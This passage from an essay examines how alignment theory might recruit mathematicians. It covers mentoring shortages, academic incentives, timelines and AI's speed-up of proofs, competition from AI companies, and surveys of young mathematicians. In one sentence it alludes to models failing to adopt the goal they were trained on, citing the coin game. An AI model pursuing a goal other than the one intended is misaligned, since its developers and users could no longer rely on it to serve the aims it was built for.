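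Money alone doesn't quickly fix a shortage of supervisors, as an invented example shows. Suppose a line of theory has 20 researchers, 10 of whom can supervise. Each supervisor takes two newcomers a year, and a quarter of the newcomers stay, so the field gains 5 people a year. If a newcomer needs four years to become a supervisor, the field can take only 20 newcomers a year for the first four years, even if a funder doubles everyone's stipend.

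A funder can avoid the delay by recruiting senior people from other fields, as Resolution and MAISI (the institute Tsimerman co-founded) are trying to do. These people know how to supervise research, but many are new to alignment.

Employers also ask for experience that new mathematics PhDs often lack. The AI companies, for example, require years of engineering, and Resolution requires a long research record. ARC's work suits pure mathematicians better, but ARC is very small.

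Funding has changed more than mentoring has. Demski and Kosoy both struggled to find money in 2024 and 2025, and Resolution's grant alone is far larger than anything theorists could have applied for then. But most of the new money goes to organisations and established academics. Someone who has finished a fellowship but has no university post or job offer may be only a little better off than Demski was.

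Newcomers may also need less supervision than they used to. PIBBSS was satisfied with the few fellows it allowed to work without a mentor. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs about how they used AI. One replied that AI was probably at least as helpful to their research as their advisor, and another said they no longer had to wait for a meeting to get a question about a paper answered.

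These respondents were describing mathematics, where the literature is large and mostly settled. An AI system can explain Löb's theorem to a newcomer, but it is less clear whether it can help them choose which of Kosoy's problems to spend a year on, because experienced researchers disagree about that.

### What universities reward

A mathematician who wants a permanent post has to publish papers other mathematicians recognise. For most of its history, alignment theory has appeared on web forums, in vocabulary few mathematicians know. MacDermott asked in 2023 whether agent foundations should continue in this "idiosyncratic current form" or become more like an ordinary academic field. He knew of no good introduction that made a common-sense case for the research and looked legitimate enough for an academic to base a project on it.

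MacDermott proposed a scheme he called Reverse MATS. A junior person who knows the alignment literature would work for an experienced researcher in another field, such as information theory or complexity science, perhaps as a research assistant. The two would look for a connection between the senior researcher's methods and alignment. Any connection they found might lead to a new research agenda.

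The scheme would use the field's surplus of junior researchers to reach the senior ones it lacks. The junior partner would also keep the senior one from making basic mistakes. For example, a busy professor could build a theory on the assumption that a model adopts the goal it is trained on, which a junior partner who had read about the coin game would question.

Ammann agreed about the problem but doubted that junior people should be the main part of the solution. She asked how senior researchers would hear of such a scheme and why they would join. She thought open applications would not be enough and that organisers would also need workshops, conferences and personal networks. MacDermott expected to approach people one by one, starting with those who already worked on something related or knew someone in alignment. He believed Murfet had been one of these people. He thought a cold approach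 would be much harder.

Gietelink Oldenziel thought ideas mattered more than pay. "You don't convince academics with money," he said. An academic has to believe that a problem is tractable, that it is interesting, and above all that the methods they have spent years learning will work on it. He also liked MacDermott's idea of a course on agent foundations, which could show academics that the subject had substance. He compared it to Euclid's geometry, which has few direct applications but showed Descartes and Newton what progress by pure thought could look like. Iliad's month-long course, which began less than three years later, does something similar for students.

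AISI's grants partly test what he said about money. They drew more than 800 applications, so money at least gets academics to apply, though not necessarily to change what they work on. AISI also wrote its agenda discipline by discipline, so the applicants were responding to ideas as well as money.

Neyman's exchange with Aaronson was close to Reverse MATS in practice, since an alignment researcher brought the question and a senior theorist brought the methods. AISI's grant applicants also worked with a sponsor who could warn them about bad assumptions. But Neyman and the AISI staff were already professional researchers. A recent graduate who has mainly read forum posts might not have the knowledge or confidence to tell a professor that a promising theorem doesn't address the alignment question.

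Making alignment more academic also has drawbacks. Gietelink Oldenziel guessed that 90 to 95 percent of academic research in science and engineering was irrelevant or otherwise bad. In his view, progress comes from small groups that build very specific knowledge over many years, and outsiders find it hard to tell such a group from one that is making no progress. He wanted the alignment field to bet on many of these groups, as a venture capitalist would. A hiring committee is unlikely to do that, because it has to justify each appointment by standards that the rest of the department accepts.

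Some of what MacDermott found missing has appeared since 2025. Academics can cite Levine's article or AISI's agenda in grant proposals, Appel and Kosoy have presented work at a learning theory conference, and Iliad is supporting a peer-reviewed journal. Universities have not yet shown that they will give anyone tenure for publishing in that journal.

Mathematics departments may change faster than alignment does. Several of the young mathematicians who answered Brandenberger and colleagues said they no longer knew how hiring committees would judge them. One asked how a committee could recognise their ability if an AI system could reproduce their papers. If a list of theorems no longer secures a job, a young mathematician gives up less by spending two years on alignment. But the same change could leave fewer university posts to return to.

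### Whether theory can arrive in time

Even a funder who admires the research may doubt that it will be ready before it is needed. A theorist has to find the right definition, prove something about it, and show that real networks come close enough to meeting the theorem's assumptions. Then an AI company has to use the result. If Irving is right that superintelligence will most likely arrive in two or three years, all of this has to happen in less time than many mathematicians take to finish a doctorate.

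The field's record supports the doubt. More than a decade after the paper on FairBot, nobody can apply its results to a large neural network. MIRI, which had worked on the theory longest, came to think that success in time was very unlikely.

The usual reply to the objection that theory is too slow is that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, and slower research would matter a great deal if that took ten years. A newer reply is that AI systems can now prove theorems, so the past may be a poor guide to how long theory takes.

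*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes the most dramatic example. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents had produced it in 88 hours, equivalent to roughly 100 years of continuous work by one agent if they all ran throughout. The proof consisted of a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of computer-checked Lean code. When Gamburd wrote, no one was publicly known to have read it in full.

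How much would this help alignment theory? Suppose, as an invented example, that a project takes eight years: three to find the definitions, three to prove the theorems and two to test them on real networks. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster, the project takes

3 + 0.3 + 2 = 5.3 years.

Even if proofs were instant, the other two stages would take five years, which is too long if superintelligence arrives in three. If AI also halves the time for those stages, the total falls to 1.5 + 0.3 + 1 = 2.8 years, just in time. The reply therefore depends mostly on whether AI can help people find and test definitions.

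Mathematicians disagree about whether AI will be good at inventing new concepts and frameworks. Some of those interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* thought it would not. Tsimerman answered that people had said the same about contest problems and then about research problems. Klainerman (2026) is also sceptical, arguing in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that optimising for a fixed objective doesn't explain how anyone would discover calculus or quantum mechanics.

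Peter Sarnak, Tsimerman's former supervisor, has suggested a test that could help settle this. According to Gamburd, he would give an AI system a famous conjecture in number theory in its original form, with no access to outside data or theory, and ask whether it is true. He expects the system to fail, because the known proof depends on theories that mathematicians had to invent first. Alignment theorists are in a somewhat similar position, since they have few established theories to build on. An AI that passed Sarnak's test would be much stronger evidence for Resolution's plan than one that solves old problems with existing tools.

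A proof that nobody understands would also be less useful in alignment than in pure mathematics. If Lean accepts a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the statement is true as written, and the question is settled. But a theorem about AI safety will rest on assumptions that no real system meets exactly. When engineers find that one of these assumptions fails, they need someone who knows where the proof used it and whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

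Funders' doubts seem to have weakened since 2025, at least at Coefficient Giving, which funded both Resolution and MAISI. But the reason for those doubts remains, because the AI progress that makes theorems easier to prove may also leave less time to prove them.

### Competition from AI companies

In December 2025 the number theorist Ken Ono left a tenured post at the University of Virginia for Axiom Math, a start-up founded by his former student Carina Hong. Axiom wants to build an AI mathematician that can find new problems as well as solve them. According to Sofokleous10's *Ο θρύλος των μαθηματικών που εγκαταλείπει την ακαδημαϊκή ζωή* (2025), it had already hired researchers from Meta and raised $64 million. That sum is more than six times MAISI's first grant. Ono helps make the system more capable by writing problems that require deep understanding and designing tests that measure its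 progress.

Ono was already among the best-paid professors at his university and said he wasn't moving for the money. Exame's *Gênio da matemática troca estabilidade pela ideia dessa jovem de 24 anos* (2025) gives some of his reasons. He feared for federal research funding and was spending more and more time on university politics. He had also felt his advantage over AI models shrinking, and spent months grieving for his professional identity before he decided to work with them. Ono said he now had a chance to help change how the world works, which a pure mathematician rarely gets. Alignment organisations offer mathematicians a similar chance, so they are competing with companies on the purpose of the work as well as on pay.

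Ono expected others to follow. Tsimerman announced in July 2026 that he was going to OpenAI to work on safety, but soon co-founded MAISI instead. Anthropic employs Levent Alpöge, who worked on the Navier–Stokes problem with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The mathematician who began the forum discussion expected many more senior colleagues to leave for companies, but gave no numbers. These accounts show that companies can attract mathematicians at the top of the profession, but not how many have gone.

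Alignment recruiters have to worry that a recruit will move to work that makes AI less safe. When considering academics, Gietelink Oldenziel looked first for real concern about alignment, because people without it might "run off doing capability work". He thought it almost as harmful when people used "alignment" as a vague label for whatever they already liked doing. In AI, a brilliant solution to the wrong problem can leave everyone less safe. The forum discussion suggests that mathematicians may be slow to see this danger because their own work carries little risk of this kind. One participant pointed out that working on a mathematical problem can hardly make it worse, except by giving others bad advice.

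One defence of company jobs, which Tsimerman gave when he chose OpenAI, is that some safety research can only be done at the companies that have the models. Another is that many of these people are leaving mathematics anyway. Suppose a series of talks about AI leads six mathematicians into alignment and three into capabilities work. If all nine would otherwise have stayed in mathematics, the talks do good only if each alignment recruit helps more than half as much as each capabilities recruit harms. If the three would have gone to a company to work on capabilities anyway, the talks did no harm. If some of the six would have done so too, the talks both added them to alignment and kept them out of capabilities work. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why recruiting is less risky now than when almost nobody was leaving mathematics.

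Other mathematicians do not want to be associated with AI companies. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit Alpöge. In the same week, 25 leading mathematicians signed a letter calling AI companies' behaviour a threat to intellectual work. Weinreich (2026) argues in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that mathematicians should not use AI at all. He writes that if an AI system causes a tragedy, the public will judge mathematicians by who paid them and who they worked for.

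This anger might send some people to independent nonprofits, but it won't help them recruit anyone who follows Weinreich completely, because ARC and Resolution both rely on AI systems to do research.

### What AI's results have done to the supply of people

In 2025, the mathematician who started the forum discussion explained the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to colleagues, who stared in disbelief. In 2026 they still stared, but they also asked, "So what should I do now?" By then AI systems were solving problems that some of them had worked on for years.

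The best data come from an online questionnaire by Brandenberger and colleagues, three mathematicians at MIT. Between 17 September and 8 October 2026, 268 people from nearly 60 institutions answered it. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Of the respondents, 69.9 percent said that over the past couple of months they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reports several of the other results.

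| Young mathematicians who said they were... | Share |
|---|---|
| Less likely to continue in academic mathematics | 69.9% |
| More likely to continue | 9% |
| Expecting AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get | 76.3% |
| Less motivated to do research because of AI | 76.5% |
| Worried that research funding will move to AI companies | 69% |
| Not enjoying using AI for research | 54.8% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The questionnaire spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues say the study was not rigorous. A fall in someone's chance of staying from 95 to 90 percent counts the same as a fall from 95 to 10 percent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* calls the result a striking omen but cautions that people may not do what they now expect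 to do.

The question about staying in mathematics didn't ask for a reason either, and AI is not the only possible reason. In March 2025, before AI had solved any of these famous problems, another survey asked young biomedical researchers in the United States about their plans. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports that a third of those who had planned academic careers no longer thought one likely. The government was restricting science funding at the time, and mathematicians depend on some of the same funding. But the answers about motivation and jobs do mention AI, so it probably explains at least some of the change.

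Older mathematicians seemed calmer about AI, at least in the summer of 2026. A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 people at the International Congress of Mathematicians that July and was surprised that many were optimistic about their own work. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal that month, expected mathematicians to supply theories and ideas while AI handled technical details. Jeremy Avigad, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, said people early in their careers were generally more anxious because they were less established.

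Opinions from July or September may already be out of date. The interviews took place before the Navier–Stokes announcement, and nearly all the questionnaire answers came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts at once. The next day Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, said the company had "annihilated" his field of research. On 20 November Alpöge claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Revue21's *Maths et IA*.

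Worry about AI's effect on mathematics is also different from worry about AI safety. Klainerman thinks OpenAI's releases have harmed young researchers, yet he calls fears of human extinction widely exaggerated and treats making AI reliable as an engineering problem. Terence Tao, who helped develop the theory behind one of Levine's problems, is doing very little mathematics at the moment. Bumiller's *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* describes him as occupied with what AI is doing to the profession. More than 100 mathematicians founded the Association for Human Mathematics in September, and it had about 700 members within weeks. That is more than the roughly 600 people who worked on technical AI safety in 2025, but the association's purpose is to protect human mathematicians from AI.

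Some of the new money also encourages people to stay where they are. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised $15 million to a fund that supports mathematicians, according to VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề*.

Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of the survey's written comments, chosen at random, and very few of these mentioned alignment as a career. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety, but only if they became worried enough about existential risk and believed they could make a difference. A few others wrote that the danger to humanity mattered far more than the future of mathematics, but didn't say they planned to work on it. The unpublished comments may include more like these, and the questionnaire didn't ask about AI safety jobs.

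Applications are better evidence than opinions, because applying takes effort. Iliad added three extra fellowship cohorts, which suggests that good applicants are not scarce, though Iliad gave no numbers. Tsimerman told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity from his medal to direct people into AI safety as much as he could.

Many of the mathematicians who are now unhappy may not enjoy the work alignment groups offer. More than half of those who answered the question dislike using AI for research, and several wrote that they missed struggling with a problem themselves. At ARC, Winer supervises eight AI agents while he works. Gietelink Oldenziel's three requirements for a recruit included accepting that large language models are here to stay and being interested in how deep learning works in practice. Someone who leaves mathematics because AI has taken the pleasure out of proving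 theorems could have the same experience in alignment theory, unless they come to care more about what the theorems are for.
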